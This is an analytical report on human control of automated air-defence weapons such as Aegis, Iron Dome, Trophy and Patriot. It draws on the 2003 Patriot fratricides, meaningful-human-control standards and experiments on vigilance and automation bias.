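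Written rules are difficult to check because they interact. If each of 12 statements may or may not apply to a given track, there are 4,096 possible combinations. Many could never occur, but no crew will check all the rest by reading the statements. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a better method. When an Aegis ship arrives in a new area, the crew runs the system for some time with the radar on and the doctrine statements active but the weapons disabled, and watches which real traffic triggers the statements. If a statement would have caused the ship to fire at a scheduled airliner, the crew can rewrite it before anyone is hurt. Even with such routines, learning has been slow. Galluch, an officer with decades of Aegis experience, told Scharre that understanding the system's complexity had been "a thirty-year process".

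Engineers do part of this work ashore. Watermolen describes tests that begin with desktop simulations and go on to land sites and trials at sea. Nicholas Fronzo, the Aegis programme director at the centre, told her that engineers report known defects to the fleet so that crews can work around them. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) reports in *Aegis Modernization Program* that trials in fiscal year 2024 continued to raise concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the ship's display system and its older SPY-1 radar. Operators rely on both to decide whether to use the veto, so human supervision is a less dependable backup than a diagram of the system would suggest, although the finding does not mean that Aegis fires at the wrong targets.

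### Iron Dome and the choice not to fire

Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, has been used in combat since 2011. It intercepts a rocket only if the predicted landing point makes that worthwhile. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the settings for this decision depend on the operational situation. If a rocket is heading for an empty field, the battery can save its interceptor for one heading for a town.

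A rocket whose motor has burnt out follows a path that physics makes fairly predictable. Without air resistance, it would travel a distance of

*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*

where *v* is its speed, *θ* its angle of climb and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 45 degrees, a rocket with a range of 20 km leaves at about 443 m/s and stays in the air for about 64 seconds. Because the speed is squared, an error of 1% in measuring it moves the predicted impact point by about 2%, or 400 m. A real battery has to allow for drag, wind and badly made rockets, so this is only a sketch of the problem.

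Suppose the computer predicts that a rocket will land 300 m short of a town, and its prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 400 m. The rocket then has about a 23% chance of reaching the town's edge or beyond. A few more seconds of tracking might cut the standard deviation to 100 m, which would reduce the chance to about one in 740. But waiting leaves less time to intercept the rocket. Someone has to decide beforehand how certain the computer must be before it leaves a rocket alone, and how wide a margin to draw around each protected place.

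Someone also has to draw the map. If families have moved into tents on land that the map still marks as empty, people can die even when the calculation is accurate. Definitions of autonomous weapons usually miss this case because they cover the use of force, and here the weapon uses none. But people have still partly handed a life-and-death judgement to software. An operator who disagrees must notice that the computer has not proposed a launch and order one, which is harder than approving a launch it has proposed.

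Firing by mistake is usually less serious because a rocket has no crew, though an unnecessary interception still wastes a missile and scatters debris. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the choice between semi-automatic and automatic mode depends on the nature and imminence of the threat. A single rocket that stays in the air for a minute often leaves time for an operator to approve the interception.

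### Why nobody can approve a tank's defensive shot

An active protection system on a tank detects an incoming rocket or missile, assesses its speed and path as Phalanx does, and fires at it, usually with a small rocket or a blast of pellets. Examples include Trophy, which Israel uses on its Merkava tanks, and the Russian Arena. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models that physically attack the projectile, including some that armies never adopted, and found that every one was designed to go from detection to firing without human intervention.

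Tank protection systems engage automatically because the distances are so short. If a tank's radar first detects a rocket-propelled grenade 50 m away, flying at 300 m/s, the grenade will arrive in 0.17 seconds. A person waiting for a flash of light, with a finger already on a button, needs about 0.2 seconds to press it. The crew therefore could not approve or veto the shot in time, even if the decision took no thought.

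Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 m away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile launched from within 10 m. The 400 m figure must include more than reaction time, because a missile travelling at 300 m/s covers only 90 m in 300 milliseconds. The estimate still explains why manufacturers treat reaction speed as the main measure of performance.

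A guided missile launched from 3 km away at the same speed takes about 10 seconds to arrive. If a sensor detected the launch, the crew might have time to press a button, but it is hard to see what they would be deciding, since no crew wants the missile to hit. It might help them to know who is standing beside the tank, because the defensive blast can injure soldiers on foot or civilians. They have to consider that risk before switching the system on, because it tests the projectile's speed and path but does not check for bystanders.

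According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the US military had never fielded such a system by 2017, partly because of the very short reaction times and this danger to civilians and friendly troops. The US Army has since put Trophy on some of its Abrams tanks.

Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when it used Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006. The difference suggests that Trophy helped, but the size of its effect is unclear because the enemy, the terrain and the Israeli tactics were all different. Boulanin and Verbruggen also cite a report that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 conflict, but they add that armies had used such systems too little for anyone to know much about the effects on people nearby.

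A crew can override the system or switch it off if it goes wrong, which protects people from later shots. Published details suggest that Trophy, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. The designers apparently wanted someone to be able to switch it off, even though nobody could approve individual shots.

### Whether control has moved or disappeared

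The table sets out what people fix before an automatic engagement, going by public descriptions of the systems.

| Weapon | Criteria | Sectors | Activation | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Speed limits and predicted path | Directions clear of the ship's own structure | Crew selects automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft; boats with an operator's help in early Block 1B guns |
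| C-RAM | Path of the incoming projectile | Airspace clear of known friendly flights | Crew arms the gun | Rockets, artillery and mortar shells |
| Aegis | Doctrine statements | Ranges, bearings and heights in the statements | Crew selects the mode and unlocks the launcher | In full automatic mode, anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Iron Dome | Predicted impact point | Map of protected areas | Crew selects the mode | Rockets and missiles that threaten those areas |
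| Tank protection | Speed and path | Directions that the sensors and launchers cover | Crew switches it on before contact | Projectiles about to hit the vehicle |

Bode and Watts describe human control as the input and supervision of several people at different stages of targeting. This gives some support to the view that control has simply moved earlier, to the many decisions in the table. They also quote a much stricter demand, from the scholar Lucy Suchman, that people deliberate about a target before every attack. None of these weapons meets that demand in automatic mode.

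The claim is right about categories of object. A captain who permits automatic fire at low, fast, approaching objects has really decided which kinds to destroy, and may have decided more carefully than an operator could in ten seconds. But nobody decided in advance about the particular object that appears on the radar, because nobody knew it would exist, so that part of control is lost. How much this matters depends on what a person would have added by looking. A person could add almost nothing when a grenade is 50 m from a tank, but when an aircraft is 100 km from an Aegis ship, they might radio it, check a flight schedule or consider that the pilot may be lost.

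Different people also make the earlier decisions. An engineer sets the logic, a crew writes the doctrine statements or adjusts the speed limits, and an officer chooses when to activate the system. Each may reasonably assume that someone else has planned for the difficult cases. In 1991, no one person had decided what the Jarrett's gun should do if another ship's chaff drifted into its view.

*Army of None* develops the objection that rules set in advance fail in novel cases. Scharre argues that organisations run dangerous machinery safely by accumulating experience of normal conditions, and that war is not a normal condition. A crew can learn how Aegis's doctrine statements respond to peacetime traffic by watching the system with its weapons disabled, but a battle brings combinations the crew has never seen. An enemy also looks for gaps in the rules. If it learned a gun's minimum speed setting,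 for example, it could attack with slower drones until a person changed the setting.

Adding rules is only a partial remedy because, as Scharre points out, it lets a system handle more situations but makes its behaviour harder for users to predict. Narrowing the list of targets works better because fewer unexpected objects can qualify. Very few innocent objects fly straight at a tank at 300 m/s, but many innocent aircraft fly towards warships, and a rule about speed and course leaves out most of what a careful person would want to know about them.

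People often handle novel cases badly under pressure, which weakens the objection. The Yugiri's gunnery officer did, as did the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A rule written calmly but with too little information should be compared with a judgement made in seconds with somewhat more information.

Crews can reduce the disadvantage of the rule by writing or confirming it as late as possible. An officer who selects automatic mode with a missile already on the radar and no friendly aircraft nearby knows nearly as much as an operator approving the shot would. If the officer leaves the gun in automatic mode overnight, the permission covers anything that flies past before morning.

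## The operator's veto and Patriot's automatic mode

A weapon in automatic mode fires unless its operator vetoes the engagement. The record of the US Army's Patriot missile system shows unusually clearly how this changes the operator's job. Patriot crews can use automatic mode or a mode in which they give the order to fire themselves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, which led to several inquiries.

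The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984. A battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, where two operators sit at screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Much of the public information about how soldiers have used the two modes comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who started working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His account in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) relies partly on memory. He also took part in the dispute he is judging, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode long before the accidents, but the official reports support many of his main points.

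### The same engagement in two modes

In both modes, Patriot's computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions). According to Bode and Watts, the computer bases the classification on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including its point of origin and whether it obeys the airspace rules. The modes differ in what happens after classification.

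| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the label | The operators can check it before they authorise a shot | The operators can check it only until the system fires |
| Decision to fire | No missile leaves unless an operator authorises it | The system fires unless an operator halts the engagement |
| Operators unsure | They can wait, and the system holds fire | They must halt the engagement to gain time |
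| Launcher goes from standby to ready | The system still needs authorisation | The system can fire at once |
| Missile in flight | An operator can abort it | An operator can abort it |

Suppose a crew faces 100 real missiles and 100 false tracks. It makes the right decision in time for 80 of each and does nothing about the rest. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fails to fire at 20 missiles but never fires at a false track. In automatic mode, it fires at every missile but also at 20 false tracks. The crew is equally skilled in both cases, so the mode alone determines who is harmed when it doesn't act in time.

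To use the veto, an operator also needs a reason to doubt the machine. Hawley notes that a supervising operator gets information about the system through a "machine intermediary", typically a computer. If the computer mislabels an aircraft as a missile, the screen shows a missile. An operator with no other source of information, such as a radio link to a headquarters with a wider radar picture, has little reason to veto the engagement.

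Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few of what he calls decision leverage points, where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. For example, an operator might want the system to fire by itself at anything falling steeply from enemy territory, but wait for approval if the track began over friendly territory. Without a setting for that, the operator has to trust the logic as a whole or override it one track at a time.

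### Logic from a system built for nuclear war

Hawley found the automatic mode so different from the semi-automatic one that he asked a systems engineer at one of the main contractors where its logic had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, the computer mostly ran the battle by itself.

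This made sense for Safeguard, whose task was to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Very little friendly traffic flies there, and a nation under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where mistakes in classifying and identifying tracks are far more likely. Hawley writes that the Army included the automatic mode because it was available and because a mostly automatic defence might have been useful in some Cold War situations.

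Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. Studies that Hawley took part in before 1984 supported the opposite view, at least for aircraft and other conventional air threats, because they found the logic too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode, but it stayed in the system.

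The 1991 Gulf War reversed this policy. Upgrades beginning in 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds during the war. According to Hawley, such engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. Semi-automatic mode did not give the crews enough help, so they had a sound technical reason to switch to automatic.

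The Army then drew a much broader conclusion than the war supported. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional inquiry that put the success rate below 9%. Even if the official figures were right, they would be evidence of how well Patriot hit ballistic missiles, and little evidence of how well it recognised friendly aircraft. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in automatic mode, which he attributes to misclassification and misidentification. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft during the war, and he believes the Army became complacent.

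In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper applying research on people and automation to air defence. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but did not persuade them. After the war, the Army lowered the experience level of its Patriot crews and cut their training, although the crews now had to supervise a more complex process.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In 2003 Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. It was not generally tasked with shooting down aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts who advise the US Secretary of Defense. Both friendly aircraft therefore became targets only because a battery mistook them, or something near them, for a missile.

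The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the first loss. Ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, known as Mode 4, before take-off, and it worked. The board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times, so the board concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures may not have triggered a cockpit warning. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew that their system had failed.

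The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, whether or not it was in automatic mode. The crew could challenge aircraft in Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. However, if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

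At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in the time zone the board used), the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. It had just begun to descend from a little under 18,000 feet (5,500 m). Its path now fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot screen showed one heading straight for the battery. The crew challenged the track by IFF, got no answer and fired an interceptor, which killed both airmen instantly.

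The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. As an invented example, suppose that such missiles worldwide approach at 200 to 1,200 m/s, but the enemy's type never flies slower than 500 m/s. A jet descending at 220 m/s would fit the worldwide range but not the enemy's. However, Bode and Watts point out that defining the target more precisely makes the system more likely to fail to recognise a real missile.

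The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the few seconds that Bode and Watts say Patriot operators have to use their veto. Their figure may be right for many engagements. A minute is enough time to question the computer's classification, though the crew had poor communications and few people to ask. Waiting might have saved the aircraft, because the board believed the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because its target would have been the crew's own radar. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

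This may not have been a failed veto. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode, but it writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone actively decided to fire. Bode and Watts quote Scharre's account in *Army of None* that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. If so, a person in the loop approved a wrong label. Hawley's criticism of the automatic mode would then apply to this accident only indirectly, through the habit of trust that the mode had encouraged.

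American investigators reached a narrower conclusion than the British board. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, reports US Central Command's explanation that the aircraft's transponder failed, leading the system to misidentify the plane. The British board listed the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors. Both inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the British board faulted those rules for not doing enough to prevent a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

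### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. In automatic mode, the computer could still follow tracks and prepare engagements, but the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. Returning a launcher to ready became, in effect, a way to approve firing.

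The second accident happened under this arrangement. Hawley's account and the press reports of Central Command's findings give roughly this sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track.
2. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, and the staff took the reports as accurate.
3. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
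4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the track as soon as it was ready. Two interceptors went up.
5. An interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to his aircraft carrier. The agreement between the two batteries probably reassured the staff, but it was weak confirmation if the same interference affected both radars.

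According to Hawley, the tactical director wanted the launchers prepared and did not mean to order a shot. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An operator would still have had to authorise the launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, preparing the launchers removed the only thing stopping the system from firing.

Press reports differ on what the order was. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as finding that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's account quite well. But a newspaper report archived in the AI Incident Database states that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. That would mean someone deliberately decided to fire at a missile that did not exist, whereas in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire. His account is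 more convincing because it explains how an order to get ready could end in a launch, but the public summaries do not establish which version is right.

The accounts also differ on what the system mistook for a missile. The Defense Science Board and Central Command's summary treat the F/A-18 as an aircraft that Patriot misclassified. Hawley writes that the original track corresponded to nothing, and that the aircraft was in the wrong place when the interceptor began to search. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged it. If he is right, an operator using the veto would have had to recognise that the track was false, which is harder than recognising a friendly aircraft because there is nobody to call on the radio and no transponder to challenge.

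The tactical director could still have aborted the engagement after the launch. An Army board of inquiry later found that he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand from a general. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The board's reasoning shows the burden that a veto can put on one officer. After giving an order that he may have thought harmless, he was supposed to realise within seconds that it had caused a missile to be fired, that the target was false and that he should abort the engagement.

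### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley writes that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the war, or 18%, were fratricides. His total matches the Defense Science Board's count, but not all 11 were ballistic missile engagements. Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. It classified one of the aircraft, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, so only ten of the 11 fit his description even if the false track that led to the F/A-18 engagement counts as a ballistic missile.

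The Defense Science Board counts three fratricide incidents because it includes one in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Bode and Watts identify the aircraft as an F-16 whose pilot had received a warning that a radar was targeting him. The Arms Control Association reports nine Iraqi missiles destroyed, two of them by the newer PAC-3 interceptor, but the Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success. The Board's list of briefings includes one on Patriot "volleys 2-15", probably because batteries fired more than once at some targets.

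The risk to each friendly flight was also much lower than the share of shots that hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board estimated that the radars of the roughly 60 deployed Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to cause an accident eventually. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the ballistic missiles it engaged caused damage or loss of life.

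### Why the safeguards failed

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls, listing IFF first. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second shortfall was that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share information well enough, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. The board considered this suitable for a heavy missile attack but not for skies with many friendly aircraft.

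These faults did not contribute equally to the two accidents. Together, the British board and Hawley give enough detail for a rough comparison, but most of the entries below are inferences.

| Possible remedy | Tornado | F/A-18, on Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| Working Mode 4 IFF | Would have prevented the classification, according to the British board | Little help, since the original track was not an aircraft |
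| Tighter missile criteria | Would probably have excluded the aircraft | Uncertain, because the false track may have looked like a real missile |
| Better link to headquarters | Would probably have helped | Little help by itself, since headquarters gave the order |
| Semi-automatic mode | Little help if the crew authorised the shot anyway | Would have required a separate decision to fire |
| More time before firing | The computer would probably have changed its label | Might have exposed the false track |

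No technical remedy in the table would clearly have prevented both losses. This supports a view common to all three diagnoses in some form, that training and trust mattered as much as any single fault. The British board found that the battery crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but the training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The Army's board criticised "rote drills" that replaced critical thinking. Hawley argues that such drills leave people, like the software, able to handle only the cases they were prepared for.

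Hawley does not want operators to distrust the system all the time. In a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that checked every track could let some of them through. Crews therefore have to know when to trust the computer, and Hawley thinks this takes long practice with difficult cases, in which trainees see the system fail as well as succeed. The Army had instead treated trust as the starting point, which left operators open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

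Even a well-trained operator finds it hard to stay alert while nothing happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. Hawley writes that people who have been watching a system run by itself are slower to notice a problem and take longer to regain control, so they spend part of that minute working out what is happening.

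A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is more modest, and thinks specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce but are very weak at predicting when they will occur or how many there will be.

### The Army's response, and Patriot today

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded first. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controlling authority. This was stricter than semi-automatic mode because the approval had to come from outside the battalion. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get that approval against a ballistic missile, and that the decision in essence took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic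 missiles for Patriot to engage, so the new rule was never tested during the war.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's main actions, with changes to the software, displays and training. The Army did part of this. According to Hawley, it changed the chain of command and control to add more oversight of engagement decisions, and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors now taught trainees to query the system about how it had classified and identified a track. He thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

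He doubted in 2017 that this was enough. The Army had not made the training much longer and had mostly added new material to old courses. It still routinely rotated operators out before they became really proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the test script. These test results are his strongest evidence, because they come from crews who trained after the reforms. He gives no figures, so his account does not show whether such incidents had become rarer.

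Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, and most of the serious evaluation comes shortly before deadlines, when redesign is expensive. By then it is easier to add a warning to the training course than to change the engagement logic to give operators more points where they can intervene.

Hawley also doubts the legal standard. Bode and Watts write that since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before missile defences use lethal force, but that nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials consider the requirement met if there is "a warm body" at the control station. He argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever controls the crew has. This is a fair description of a crew that has learned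 never to question what the screen shows, but it goes too far as a definition, since even a poorly trained crew can sometimes stop a shot. After 35 years working on the subject, Hawley was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision.

Information about the present system is less complete. The Defense Science Board expected MEADS, a new system, to replace Patriot by about 2015, but the United States left that programme and kept upgrading Patriot. DOT&E reports that the Army tested one major software version, Post Deployment Build-7, with users at White Sands Missile Range from May 2012 to January 2013. In 2017 Patriot still had both semi-automatic and automatic modes, and the Air Force still held engagement authority over American batteries. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and other states also operate Patriot and may give their crews different rules. None of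 this shows how often any crew now selects automatic mode, or whether the software still lets a change in launcher status start an engagement.

Early reports do not reliably show whether the problem has returned. When the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, suspicion first fell on surface-to-air missiles. According to sources cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired at them, which would mean that a person fired the shots, not an automatic system.

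## Meaningful human control and the evidence on human error

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard that requires a person to have enough understanding, time and power to decide on a use of force, although governments and researchers dispute how much is enough. It would rule out an operator approving a shot without understanding it, or holding a veto without having time to use it. Any case for the standard also has to account for the airliners and friendly aircraft that people have shot down when they made the decision themselves.

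### The standard that Article 36 proposed

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. That year, a government spokesperson said weapons would "always be under human control", which left open what would count as control. Bode and Watts write that Article 36 wanted the phrase to start a discussion about this, so its vagueness was partly deliberate.

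In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out a minimum for meaningful human control. They wrote that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, but does so "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode could therefore fall short of this standard even if the battery met the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

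Bode and Watts draw three elements of human control from two 2020 publications, one by SIPRI and the ICRC and the other by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. The technological element covers limits built into the weapon, such as the types of target it can attack. The conditional element covers where, when and for how long people use it. The decision-making element covers what the operator understands and can do. Both publications call for all three elements, but neither specifies their relative weight.

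The weighting matters a great deal for air defence, where the limits on the weapon are often tight and the operator's part is small. The Campaign concluded that Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within narrow settings, fire at munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts disagree, arguing that limits on the weapon cannot make up for an operator who is unable to judge the target.

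A NATO research team divided control more finely. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, list its six dimensions:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour, either live or through limits set in advance
- time to decide and act
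- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict what the system will do

The team treated each of these as a matter of degree. An operator with eight seconds and a good radar picture has more control than one with the same time and the same button but a poor picture. This is more realistic than a yes-or-no test, but somebody still has to set the minimum. Boardman and McNeish report that several governments have complained that the term "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous for law.

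### Twenty-eight systems and three conditions

Bode and Watts's catalogue covers 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. Each entry describes the system's history, targets, upgrades and automatic functions. Where they could find the data, Bode and Watts also recorded how quickly the system can go from detection to firing in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as indirect measures of human control. Several close-in weapons reportedly need about six seconds. The S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about a target, and stop the attack if necessary, in that time.

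They combine the catalogue with studies of five shootdowns. Three involved airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International 752 in 2020. The other two are the Patriot fratricides of 2003. From these they derive three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack:

1. The operator understands how the system chooses targets and knows its weaknesses, such as the kinds of track it tends to misclassify.
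2. The operator understands the situation well enough to judge what the track might be.
3. The operator can scrutinise the machine's choice and does not trust it too readily.

The operator must also be able to abort the attack. A Patriot operator meets all three conditions if he or she knows that the computer can mistake a descending jet for an anti-radiation missile, knows that friendly jets are on their way home, and has a minute and a working radio to check. An operator with the same knowledge but only four seconds can suspect a mistake but cannot check, so the third condition fails.

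Bode and Watts want international law to include these conditions. They also argue that decades of using air defence systems have lowered the standard for what counts as human control. They define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. In their view, governments have come to accept, without ever saying so, that a few seconds of supervision is an appropriate role for a person. They think this norm undercuts the treaty talks.

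### Does the catalogue show a changed norm?

A catalogue of equipment can show what machines can do, but a norm concerns what people do and what they think is right. Bode and Watts acknowledge this gap. Their sources include manufacturers' marketing, press reports and think-tank studies. Makers and ministries seldom publish failed tests, and outsiders rarely know the rules of engagement. Crews may not use the automatic functions at all, so Bode and Watts call their entries indicative. A system that can respond in six seconds may have a crew that keeps it in manual mode and spends a minute on each track.

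The claim that the standard has fallen also requires evidence that it was once higher. Bode and Watts find that higher standard in the Second World War, when gunners followed aircraft by hand, and they date the decline to when supersonic aircraft and better missiles arrived. That change was real, but the trend since about 1980 is less clear, because Phalanx could already run the whole engagement sequence when it entered service. The US Army advised Patriot crews against automatic mode in 1984, came to favour it after 1991, and added oversight after 2003. Some upgrades also help the operator. Thales, which makes the French Crotale system, says that its infrared camera lets a person tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which the radar cannot do.

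Bode and Watts chose the five shootdowns because something had gone wrong, so the cases are better evidence of how control fails than of how often it does. After the Iran Air shootdown, the US Navy started a seven-year research project and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays, which suggests that it did not consider its crew's performance acceptable. This response counts partly against a settled norm. Bode and Watts answer that such changes were tactical, and that nobody asked whether so much automation was desirable. Patriot kept its automatic mode, which supports this last point.

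Their best evidence is what officials and campaigners have said. In November 2014 Lord Astor told Parliament, for the Ministry of Defence, that a human authorised every release of weapons in British operations. He said that people also acquired the targets, except with Phalanx, but that a human still had to authorise Phalanx to fire. In automatic mode, the only human authorisation Phalanx needs is the decision to switch it on. Either British crews did not use that mode, or Lord Astor counted switching it on as authorisation. If he did, the meaning of "authorise" had shifted in the way Bode and Watts describe. The Campaign's acceptance of Iron Dome and Phalanx is also good evidence, because a group that wants strict rules had little reason to be lenient.

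Both examples, however, concern weapons that fire at munitions, so they support only the fairly narrow claim that governments and even some critics came to accept brief supervision for this kind of target with little public argument. Bode and Watts do not establish that the same tolerance has spread to weapons that attack people. The UN experts' 2026 definition also covers existing defences, so negotiators have not simply left them out. A proper test would compare crews' orders, training and engagement logs over several decades, but most of that material is secret. Bode and Watts call on states to disclose how they operate these weapons.

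### Experiments on vigilance and automation bias

Psychologists have studied the supervising operator's job since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. The pointer jumped a double step twelve times in each half-hour, and the men had to report each jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in every half-hour after that, although the task had not become harder.

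Operators who supervise a machine may also rely on it to do the watching for them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their 24 participants flew a simple simulation and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They detected about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the failures, so the misses came from having other work and a machine that seemed dependable. The result fits Hawley's advice that Patriot trainees should see the system fail as well as succeed.

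Automation bias can lead people to miss events that a machine fails to report, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Some had gauges and an automated aid that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it in about 65% of cases, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

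Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used a task closer to air defence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, with advice they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a weapon's software could therefore leave an operator more trusting than no course would, though the experiment measured general knowledge of AI and did not test such a course.

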